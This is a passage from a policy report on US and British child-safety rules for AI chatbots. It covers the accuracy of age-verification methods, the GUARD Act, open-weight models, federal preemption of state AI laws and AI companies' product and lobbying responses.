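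## Disputes over age checks, privacy and open models

If Congress orders companies to keep minors off AI companions, someone has to determine which users are minors. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media calls age assurance the linchpin of rules for children. But a service cannot identify children without also checking adults, and more reliable checks tend to collect more information about every user.

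### Five ways to establish an age

The simplest check asks users to type their birth date, which is all the company collects, but it fails whenever a child lies. BMG Research surveyed 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 for the British government in May 2026, and 39% said they had got around at least one age check. Those who pretended to be older most often gave a false date of birth (*Children's circumvention behaviours online*, 2026).

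To prove their age with an identity document, users photograph a passport or driving licence and usually take a selfie. Software reads the birth date, compares the selfie with the document's photo, and may test whether the selfie shows a live person. This check is accurate about the document's owner, but it requires a name, a face and an official record. It fails when a child borrows a document, and 11% of the children who had pretended to be older had used a parent's or relative's ID. It also excludes people without a document. About 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to Biometric Update's *Ofcom identifies 4 age assurance methods as highly-effective for 16 year-olds*.

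Face estimation software learns from many faces to estimate a person's age from a photograph alone, sometimes without the image leaving the phone. The American standards agency, NIST, measures its accuracy. In 2014 the best algorithm was wrong by 4.3 years on average, according to NIST's *FATE Age Estimation And Verification*. In a 2024 test designed for children's online safety, developers' average errors ranged from 2.5 to 5.2 years, Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS* reports. With errors of that size, software can easily mistake a 16-year-old for an 18-year-old.

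Companies therefore often set a higher "challenge age", such as 25, and anyone the software judges to be younger has to prove their age in another way. In NIST's 2024 test with a challenge age of 25, the software wrongly passed between 4.7% and 35.3% of minors, depending on the developer. By May 2026 the best result was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Those figures come from photographs submitted with official applications. On border photographs, the best rate in 2024 was 13%, and selfies taken in poor light may be harder still.

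Suppose a companion app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors and 150,000 are adults under 25. At the best error rate, the software lets in 1,700 minors and stops the other 98,300. At the worst 2024 error rate, it lets in 35,300. If it also classifies every adult under 25 correctly and mistakes 2% of the 750,000 older adults for someone under 25, the app must ask 165,000 adults for further proof of age, such as a passport. Most of the people asked would then be adults. A lower challenge age would spare many of them but let in more teenagers.

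The *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found that at the services it studied in late 2025, an average of only 57.8% of users who completed an age check were judged old enough. The rest included both children and young adults below a challenge age, and Ofcom cannot say how many there were of each. None of the regulations reviewed in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) sets an acceptable error rate. The paper's voice experiments also found that a model's yes-or-no answer about whether a speaker is under age may contradict its direct estimate of the speaker's age.

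Companies can also infer age from behaviour. Social media services that do this start with the age a user typed, then use a statistical model to update the estimate over time from account details and activity. OpenAI uses an estimate, or the age a user states, to decide who gets ChatGPT for Teens, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. Users don't have to submit anything new, but most chatbot activity is private conversation, so the company may have to analyse some very intimate material.

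Ofcom compared how many users four social media services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' figures were consistently lower, so they had probably missed many children, although Ofcom's estimates also counted people who had not logged in. Common Sense Media found a similar weakness when it tested ChatGPT for Teens. TLT's *Determining User Age* (2026) explains that age inference also cannot stop children from joining, because it works only after a person has used the service for a while. This is a smaller problem for ChatGPT, which admits teenagers and has to treat them differently, than for an app that must exclude them.

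California's AB 1043, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, moves the age check to the phone or computer. Parents can set up a child's device to signal the child's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or adult. The operating system or app store passes the bracket to app developers, who do not learn the child's name or birth date, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026). Common Sense Media welcomed a September 2026 social media law that relies on this signal. But the signal is only as accurate as the information the parent enters, and a teenager who sets up the phone alone or borrows an adult's laptop can probably get around it.

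### The GUARD Act's frozen accounts

The strongest objections are to the GUARD Act, which requires stricter proof of age. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) contains both the original text and the version the Judiciary Committee approved.

| Question | First text, October 2025 | Revised text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check? | Everyone who uses an AI chatbot | Everyone who uses an AI companion |
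| Which existing accounts must companies freeze? | All chatbot accounts | All AI companion accounts |
| What proof counts? | Government ID, or another reliable and accurate method | Also bank, app store or operating system records that derive from a verified ID, or another method that can identify adults |
| Who has these duties? | Anyone who owns, operates or makes available a chatbot | Anyone who makes a chatbot publicly available to consumers |

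On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account, including those of adults. They could restore an account only after its owner proved they were at least 18, and would have to recheck ages periodically. Read literally, the bill makes no exception for people who proved their age beforehand. A lonely adult could lose access to a companion overnight, even though the bill is about emotional dependence.

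California's device signal under AB 1043 would probably not satisfy the GUARD Act. The Act accepts age information from an operating system as proof if it comes from a verified identity document, but AB 1043 relies on what a parent enters. A company could argue that the signal is another commercially reasonable method, but it would have to show that the signal identifies adults "with reasonable certainty".

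### Privacy, speech and who decides

EFF, the digital rights group, accepts that the revision removed some of the bill's broadest problems, but objects to age checks that depend on a person's real identity. It argues that millions of Americans lack a current government ID or an account at a major bank, and that others will avoid a service rather than hand over such records. EFF somewhat overstates how much the checks depend on identity, since the revised text leaves room for other methods, perhaps including face estimation. But companies that face heavy penalties have good reason to choose the method easiest to defend in court.

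Anonymity may matter more with chatbots than with most websites, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor. Jibran Ludwig of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called the bill "a Trojan horse for universal online ID checks", Biometric Update reported. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that more accurate methods, such as ID checks, create risks to speech and privacy for adults as well, and that young people can easily get around many of the methods.

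Supporters can reply that a check need not create a file on anyone. The GUARD Act would make companies collect as little data as possible, delete it once they no longer need it, and share it with nobody. Several British pornography sites learn only whether a user passed. But appeals can undo these protections. In 2025 hackers may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 Discord users' identity documents from a customer service contractor, which had them because it reviewed appeals against age decisions. Any system that makes mistakes needs an appeals process, and an appeal usually requires the documents that the original check was designed to avoid collecting.

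EFF also objects that the GUARD Act overrides parents, such as one on military deployment who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The CHATBOT Act leaves more to parents, but Mullin (2026), writing for EFF in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticises its requirements too. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes a lighter alternative. Parents could switch on a "child flag" when they set up a device, apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it, and adults would not have to do anything. The flag has the same weakness as California's signal, because it protects only children whose parents turn it on.

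### What the courts have allowed

On 27 June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld 6–3 a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check ages. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law that burdens speech must serve an important public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. By January 2026, 25 states had active age-verification laws, all concerning sexual content, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

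The ruling helps efforts to keep minors away from erotic chatbots. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* accepts that the ruling probably covers these chatbots, but distinguishes them from general chatbots, whose content is mostly lawful for minors. On this point, the GUARD Act is more vulnerable than the Texas law because its definition covers friendly and emotional conversation as well as sexual content. The Supreme Court has been less clear about social media. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce an age-check law while a challenge continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

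### Britain's first year

Britain provides the best evidence on compulsory age checks. Since July 2025, its Online Safety Act has required pornography sites and other services that allow the most harmful content to use "highly effective" age assurance. Ofcom counted 69 million checks at 32 services between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

Age checks worked best on sites that only had to keep children out. The ten most popular pornography sites all introduced them, and Ofcom found that they seemed to deter many children. But 47% of the pornography sites that children visited had no checks. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, although some of the drop may have come from visitors hiding their location.

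Little changed on social media, where children remain on the service and companies have to filter what they see. In a survey at the end of 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the rules. Knowing a user's age does not by itself make a service safer, including a chatbot whose safeguards fail in long conversations.

Many people responded by using virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Estimated daily users of VPN apps in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the rules to 2.2 million, and Ofcom's latest data show that the number has stayed high. The data do not show users' ages. Only 5% of children told Ofcom that they had used a VPN in the previous six months to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may not have admitted it. Children also have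 easier ways to avoid age checks, and 53% in BMG Research's survey had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to do so.

That finding suggests a risk for companion chatbots, because users can easily replace one small app with another. Ofcom found that about 90% of the busier pornography sites it examined had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of those with little traffic. If chatbots follow the same pattern, a strict law would push some teenagers to companies that officials can't find. Even large companies may not check. In Australia, which has banned under-16s from major social media platforms, most children who still had accounts told the regulator that nobody had asked them to prove their age, according to Biometric Update.

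Britain now plans its own social media ban for under-16s, which will make age checks harder. In October 2026 Ofcom found that credit card, mobile network and email checks can show that someone is over 18 but not that they are over 16. Adam's Law relaxes its rule on chatbot memory at 16, so it requires a similar distinction.

### Models with no operator

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer needs no account, and no company can check their age, limit their hours or alert their parents. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The most capable open models need expensive hardware, but a small model on a good home computer is capable enough to serve as an AI companion.

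Open models do not necessarily behave worse than closed ones. *CAREBench* (2026) tested seven models on prompts about risks to children. The open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking failed 33.6% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, which xAI runs on its own servers, failed 33.1% of the time and produced more severe failures. But xAI can correct Grok for everyone at once, whereas a developer cannot recall weights already downloaded. When one prompt raised the loss of an AI persona, Kimi replied in character and then helped the user design a lasting memory for the relationship. A determined teenager could use such advice to build a private companion.

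Most teenagers will use an app rather than run an open model on their own laptops, and an app built on an open model still has an operator. Adam's Law puts its main duties on such operators, as did the child protection plan in Utah's HB 286, so a model that a teenager runs on a laptop falls largely outside both schemes.

The GUARD Act is less clear. Neither the first version nor the revised one exempts open models. The first made it a crime to "design, develop, or make available" certain dangerous chatbots, which clearly covered developers. The revised version drops "design" and "develop" but covers anyone who makes a chatbot "publicly available to end consumers". A file of weights alone may not count as a chatbot, since the bill defines a chatbot as a service or software application. A free program that combines the weights with a chat window probably would count, but its volunteer authors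 could not freeze users' accounts because the program has none.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let people sue developers for defective AI systems. Public Knowledge argues that people who release open models could be held liable for products they had never seen, without the money to defend themselves. The group would instead put responsibility on the company that deploys or changes a model. But someone who runs a model at home may be both the deployer and the victim, and would then have nobody to sue.

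California has addressed one version of this problem. Linux developers and EFF objected that AB 1043 would place a burden on free operating systems that have no company behind them. Legislators responded with AB 1856, which passed with no votes against. It exempts anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets others copy, share and modify it, according to Linuxiac's *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact*. The exemption applies to duties to send age signals but not to the rules for chatbots, so it does not settle who is responsible for an open companion model.

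AI safety groups disagree about open weights. Those most worried about weapons object that users can remove a model's safeguards after release. Others value open models because independent researchers can examine them and because they do not want a few companies to control the technology. Child-safety groups have mostly directed their demands at companies, so they have no obvious answer when a child uses a model that no company operates.

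### What better drafting can and cannot settle

Several of these disputes come from poor wording. Congress could let companies check ages during the 180 days before the GUARD Act took effect, and exempt from the freeze any users who had passed. It could put account duties on whoever runs a chatbot for other people, including one built on an open model, and limit those who only publish weights to duties they can perform, such as testing before release. It could also accept reusable proofs of age, where one organisation checks a person's documents and then confirms only that the person is old enough, so the chatbot company never learns who they are. People without documents would still need another route.

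Legislators can also match the strictness of an age check to the harm a mistake would do. A rough estimate may be good enough for ChatGPT's teenage version, because an adult wrongly placed there loses only some features until the error is corrected. But an adult wrongly excluded under the GUARD Act loses the whole service. Some protections, such as SB 243's suicide procedures, cover adults too and need no age check, so checks are necessary only for rules that adults would not accept for themselves.

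Other conflicts will remain however well legislators write the bills. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want no minor to have an AI companion, while EFF wants parents to decide. A law that requires users to prove they are adults cannot also let adults use a companion without proving their age. No law can both let people run unsupervised software and guarantee that a child will never use it.

*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) warns that legislators who try to close every gap in age checks will be tempted to restrict VPNs, the anonymous browsing network Tor and even the installation of open-source software. This is a particular problem for AI safety groups that want limits on releasing the most dangerous models. Child safety is a poor argument for such limits, because the small models that could serve as a teenager's private companion are among the least likely to help anyone build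 a weapon.

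## Child safety in the fight over overriding state AI laws

Child-safety groups and AI safety groups can have different fears and disagree about age checks and open models, but both need Congress to leave state AI laws in place. Nearly every law that either movement has won is a state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, and California, New York and Washington have passed laws on companion chatbots, while Congress has passed neither kind of law. A single clause in a federal law could therefore undo the work of both movements.

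Technology companies want a clause overriding state AI laws because they would rather follow one set of rules. Sam Altman told Senator Ted Cruz in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how OpenAI could comply with 50 sets of rules, Brown and O'Brien report. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law, and estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

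CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has a better argument: states can impose conflicting duties. He told a panel described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that one law may require a company to verify users' ages while another restricts the personal information it needs to do so. But Congress could resolve that conflict without cancelling other state laws, and the dispute since 2025 has mostly been about how many state laws it should cancel.

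### The ten-year ban

In 2025 Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the moratorium could have passed without Democratic votes. Senator Ted Cruz's first version would have denied states that regulated AI money from a $42 billion broadband fund, and a later one would have denied them money only from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, objected that the Commerce Secretary could still use the smaller fund to force the moratorium on every state.

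Cruz had good reason to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn. She had co-written the Kids Online Safety Act, and her state, Tennessee, has the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of artists' voices. According to Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had openly opposed the ban on state AI laws from the start. Republicans held 53 seats, so those four and a united Democratic side had just enough votes to remove the ban, but without Blackburn they might have fallen one vote short.

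On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn announced a deal. The ban would last five years, and states could keep laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice. Blackburn said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", PYMNTS reported.

But the exemption covered a "generally applicable law", with child online safety as one of the examples, only if that law could deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The text appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, a release from Cantwell's staff. Late that evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote in *The AI Moratorium* that a law aimed at AI systems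 places almost all its burden on them, so it would probably fail the test. They considered whether the condition might apply only to the last item in the exemption's list, the common law that judges make, but a comma separated the condition from the list, which suggested that it applied to every item. Any company facing enforcement could probably have asked a court to settle the question.

California's SB 243, then before the legislature, would have been an easy target. It regulated only companion chatbots, so a company could have argued that it was not generally applicable and that its whole burden fell on AI. Cantwell listed similar proposals at risk, including a New York plan to make chatbots give out suicide hotline details and a Minnesota plan to keep minors off companion chatbots used for recreation. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers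 a Path Forward* defended the deal on the grounds that it only added examples to an existing exemption for general laws. That reading supports the critics, because an exemption for general laws does not protect a law about chatbots.

### Why the deal collapsed

Opponents attacked the deal within hours. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects their statements. More than 130 organisations working on children's safety, consumer protection and responsible innovation wrote that recent state laws "burden AI systems by design" and so fell outside the exemption. On the right, Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis complained of a "semi-truck sized" loophole.

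Child-safety groups did the most to discredit the exemption, because Cruz had offered it largely for their benefit. Common Sense Media opposed it and said the senators had written it "without our input." Design It For Us warned that loopholes could deny justice to young people already harmed. Parents who had lost children, including Megan Garcia, had written to Congress the week before.

Groups concerned with AI more broadly contributed the legal interpretation. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the burden test would cover many laws on AI and children, and even the ELVIS Act, which Blackburn wanted to save. The 130 organisations made much the same argument as Arnold and Bullock, though they may have reached it independently.

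Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. On 18 June, the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee joined Cantwell and Blackburn for a public discussion of the moratorium. Attorneys general also had a practical stake, because dozens of states were then suing Meta over harm to teenagers. Cantwell warned that Meta could use the burden test against those states. Their 2026 settlement might have been harder to win if Meta had had that defence.

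Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after making it. In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Edward Markey in backing an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the budget bill, voted to keep the ban.

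The vote total makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the moratorium after he lost Blackburn's support, and other Republicans had little reason to defend it once it was going to fail. James Steyer of Common Sense Media said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Cruz blamed "outside interests" and said Trump had called the agreement "terrific". He was probably right that outside groups had changed the outcome, but their objection to the wording was sound.

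### How an exemption could divide the movements

Cruz's offer would have had lasting appeal if he had drafted it better. Exempting laws that protect children lets supporters of preemption satisfy the opponents with the most public sympathy and still override state laws on frontier AI. Parents, Republican attorneys general and conservative family groups would have less reason to fight, and AI safety groups would have to defend the frontier laws with fewer and less well-known allies.

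Child-safety groups have their own reasons to refuse a deal that exempts child-safety laws. Company lawyers will test any exemption in court, so its protection is uncertain until a judge rules. The groups also want some of the same procedures as AI safety groups, including testing and audits before release. If states can no longer regulate what developers do before releasing a product, a child-safety group might keep its ban on erotic chatbots but lose the tests that could show whether a chatbot is safe. A clause barring states from regulating AI development, for example, could have blocked the limits on training AI with children's personal information that California legislators cut from AB 1064.

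AI safety groups might also leave the coalition. They might value a federal law with real audits more than three states' frontier AI laws, and agree to give up those laws to get it. Children's laws would matter to that deal only if the federal bill threatened them too.

### From the executive order to the FRONTIER Act

Supporters of preemption made a second attempt in Congress later in 2025, which also failed. The texts since then have offered children's laws more protection, at least on paper:

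| Text | Operative words | State laws on minors | State frontier laws | Child-safety and family groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | "undue or disproportionate burden" | Exempt only if they passed this test | Blocked for five years | Rejected it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | "child safety protections" | Exempt from the planned federal bill, but not from lawsuits | Open to lawsuits and loss of funds | Common Sense Media rejected it |
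| White House framework, March 2026 | "impose undue burdens" | General laws protecting children survive | Congress should override laws on AI development | Many advocates wanted more |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | "specifically regulating the development" | Chatbot laws mostly survive | Blocked for three years | Had no specific exemption to accept |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "new substantive obligations" | Expressly preserved | Blocked on transparency, audits and incident reports | Alliance for a Better Future praised it |
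| FRONTIER Act revision, November 2026 | "floor preemption" | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Too recent to judge |

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so he used lawsuits and federal funding. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Attorney General was to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department was to identify conflicting laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them.

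The order also told officials to draft a federal law, which under section 8(b) "shall not propose preempting" lawful state rules on child safety. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2025) pointed out that the exemption nominally limits only this draft. It does not stop the task force from suing over a state's child-safety law. In Common Sense Media's *Comment on Executive Order, “Ensuring A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence”* (2025), Steyer called the order "an outrageous betrayal of the states", even though it contained an exemption for the laws he cared about most.

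His distrust was reasonable. Besides opposing Utah's HB 286, the White House tried to block a Florida bill that would have restricted AI to protect children, according to The Daily Signal. Lawsuits can also change a state's law before any court rules. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the state replaced it in May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped important testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

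On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a federal AI law. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the recommendations are not binding. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House wants Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" but let states keep laws of "general applicability", including those that protect children. The White House also asked Congress to override state laws that regulate the development of AI, which would probably include SB 53.

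This wording had a similar problem to the Cruz–Blackburn deal, because a law on companion chatbots is not general. But the White House added that states should keep their traditional powers to protect children, which could be read more broadly. The Daily Signal quoted a draft that would make AI services "take measures to protect children from potential harms", but some child-safety advocates wanted more. Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* called the promise in the December order a "political concession" to groups that had helped to defeat preemption in Congress.

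Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Section 121 would bar states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and the ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the ban would not cover models after deployment, so state laws on companion bots would survive, but that it could override the three state frontier laws. The draft would replace those laws with federal rules on transparency, incident reports and outside verification.

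The draft did not mention protecting children, which Obernolte wanted to address in separate bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, said it preserved "the ability of states and parents to protect children". Her description is fair for rules about what chatbots may say to minors, but less clearly so for Adam's Law, which requires a risk assessment before release. A company could argue that this requirement regulates development, though a state could reply that it concerns the product the company offers to children.

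Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Utah's Doug Fiefia, wrote on 16 June that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Their worry was again about uncertain wording, although the line between development and use is much clearer than an undue burden test.

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the frontier part of their draft and introduced it on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" concerning catastrophic risk on AI developers in three areas: transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The section preserves general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, state procurement rules and "laws protecting minors", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Despite the word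 "new", the summary names existing laws as the clause's targets, namely SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

The FRONTIER Act's exemption for children's laws has no burden test. Under the exemption, a state could keep the child protection plan in a bill like Utah's HB 286, but not the public safety plan for catastrophic risks.

In return, AI safety groups would get more than SB 53 gives them. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general who opted in could enforce the audit and reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the bill offered the AI safety movement a federal replacement for its state laws.

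### Who accepted the FRONTIER Act

Reactions to the bill did not divide neatly between the two movements. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *What They're Saying* quotes praise from nine organisations, which do not include Common Sense Media or Fairplay. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future called the bill "a serious step forward". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI called it "very much a step in the right direction" but added that important issues remained. Charlie Bullock, who had helped to expose the flaw in the 2025 exemption, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

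Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, objected to the preemption clause in the earlier draft. It backed the bill because the sponsors then limited the clause to catastrophic risk and left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This is the nearest thing to a successful carve-out so far. Public Knowledge did not break with AI safety groups by backing the bill, since several of them had already praised it.

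Americans for Responsible Innovation raised the most serious objections. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, pointed out that the clause would override state laws at once, while the federal market for outside assessors would take years to set up. In the meantime, there might be no state or federal audits in force. Unlike the June draft, the bill had no expiry date for preemption, and Carson feared that courts might apply the clause to laws that protect patients and consumers. The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, also wanted state laws to stand until their replacements were ready.

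Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. It changed section 9(b) to "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive. She had not released the full text by 29 November. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Two rival bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would also leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

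A federal floor removes most of the reason for a carve-out, because states can keep their stronger laws. Someone would still have to decide which laws are stronger. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but imposed smaller fines, a company could argue in court that the state law is weaker overall. A floor would also do little for companies that want a single set of rules, so the industry and its Republican allies have good reason to resist it.

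### Has a carve-out split the alliance?

No exemption for children's laws has yet clearly split child-safety groups from AI safety groups. Common Sense Media turned down such exemptions twice in 2025, for reasons that went beyond children. After the Senate's 99–1 vote, it wrote in its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) that states must keep their right to lead "on AI, social media, and other technology".

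The evidence that child-safety groups were loyal to AI safety groups is weaker than it looks, however. The 2025 exemptions were badly written or incomplete, so child-safety groups could have rejected them just to protect their own laws. A real test of loyalty would be a ban on state AI laws that AI safety groups strongly opposed but that had an exemption child-safety groups trusted. The Great American AI Act came closest, but its sponsors replaced its three-year freeze within seven weeks. The FRONTIER Act had a trustworthy exemption, but it offered AI safety groups enough that many of them supported it too.

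Republicans have also tried to trade preemption for laws that child-safety groups want. PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports that House Republican leaders planned in March 2026 to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills. Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* reports that in June Blackburn was leading talks on a deal that could include the Kids Online Safety Act, and that White House officials met child-safety groups to discuss that bill and another that would make app stores check ages. This offer was harder to refuse than a carve-out because it included a law bereaved parents had spent years campaigning for.

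Blackburn's office said the deal would override only state AI laws that covered the same subjects as the federal package. If the package dealt with children and not with frontier risk, state child-safety laws would be in danger, while SB 53 might survive. Child-safety groups would then be giving up some of their own state victories in exchange for the Kids Online Safety Act. Ash Johnson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, who supports preemption, opposed the trade, arguing that combining several disputed bills could cause them all to fail. The Senate has not passed any such deal.

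At the panel on 1 December 2026, Doug Fiefia, who had tried to join the two agendas in HB 286, proposed that states handle children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He still plans to bring his own bill back in Utah. If Congress adopted that division, the two movements would no longer need to defend the same state powers and would have to find another reason to campaign together.

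## How AI companies have responded to child-safety rules

Since 2025, AI companies have responded to child-safety rules by changing their products, lobbying against bills, supporting trade groups that fight state laws, and endorsing bills they could accept. Within a year, OpenAI opposed one California chatbot bill, wrote a ballot measure to compete with a stricter one, and endorsed a law named after a teenager whose parents are suing the company. If states keep the job of protecting children online, as Doug Fiefia proposes, AI companies will have to keep dealing with state legislatures whatever Congress does.

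### Changes to products

Most of the changes AI companies made for teenagers followed a lawsuit or a scandal. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT on 2 September 2025, a week after the Raines sued. Meta announced controls for its chatbots on 17 October, two months after Reuters reported on the company's rules about "sensual" conversations with children. Character.AI said on 29 October that it would bar users under 18, the day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists these changes and smaller ones by other companies in its July 2026 analysis of Adam's Law. Snap blocked drug-related keywords and let parents restrict its chatbot, Google tightened its content rules for teenagers who use Gemini, and xAI gave Grok a Kids Mode that requires a PIN to turn off.

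Several of these changes rely heavily on parents. Meta's changes include summaries of teenagers' chats and daily time limits, which help most when a parent reads the summaries and cares about the limits. Character.AI's ban on minors doesn't depend on parents, but it works only if the company can tell which users are minors.

In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that teenagers cannot turn off. Its features, described in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026), include quizzes and a study mode that takes students through problems step by step. OpenAI's published rules for its models also forbid romance with minors, encouragement of emotional dependence, and claims that ChatGPT is human or sentient. According to a commentary in Tech Policy Press, a chatbot that responds to a flirtatious teenager with a flat, judgmental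 "no" can leave the teenager feeling shut down.

O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure provides limited reassurance because the same teenagers may also use it for company or comfort, as Adam Raine did after starting with schoolwork.

Voluntary changes can also fail without anyone outside the company noticing. In October Common Sense Media found that parental alerts often did not arrive, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reported the finding. A company can drop such changes too, which is why attorneys general worried about who would buy Character.AI.

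### Lobbying and lawsuits

AI companies often leave it to trade groups to oppose child-safety bills publicly. The most active opponents of California's AB 1064 in 2025 were TechNet, the CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Chamber of Progress (which Google, Apple and Amazon help fund) and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the incubator Y Combinator. According to state disclosure filings reviewed in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported nearly $200,000 of lobbying in the first half of the year, the CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. Common Sense Media reported $94,000. These figures cover every bill a group worked on, not just AB 1064.

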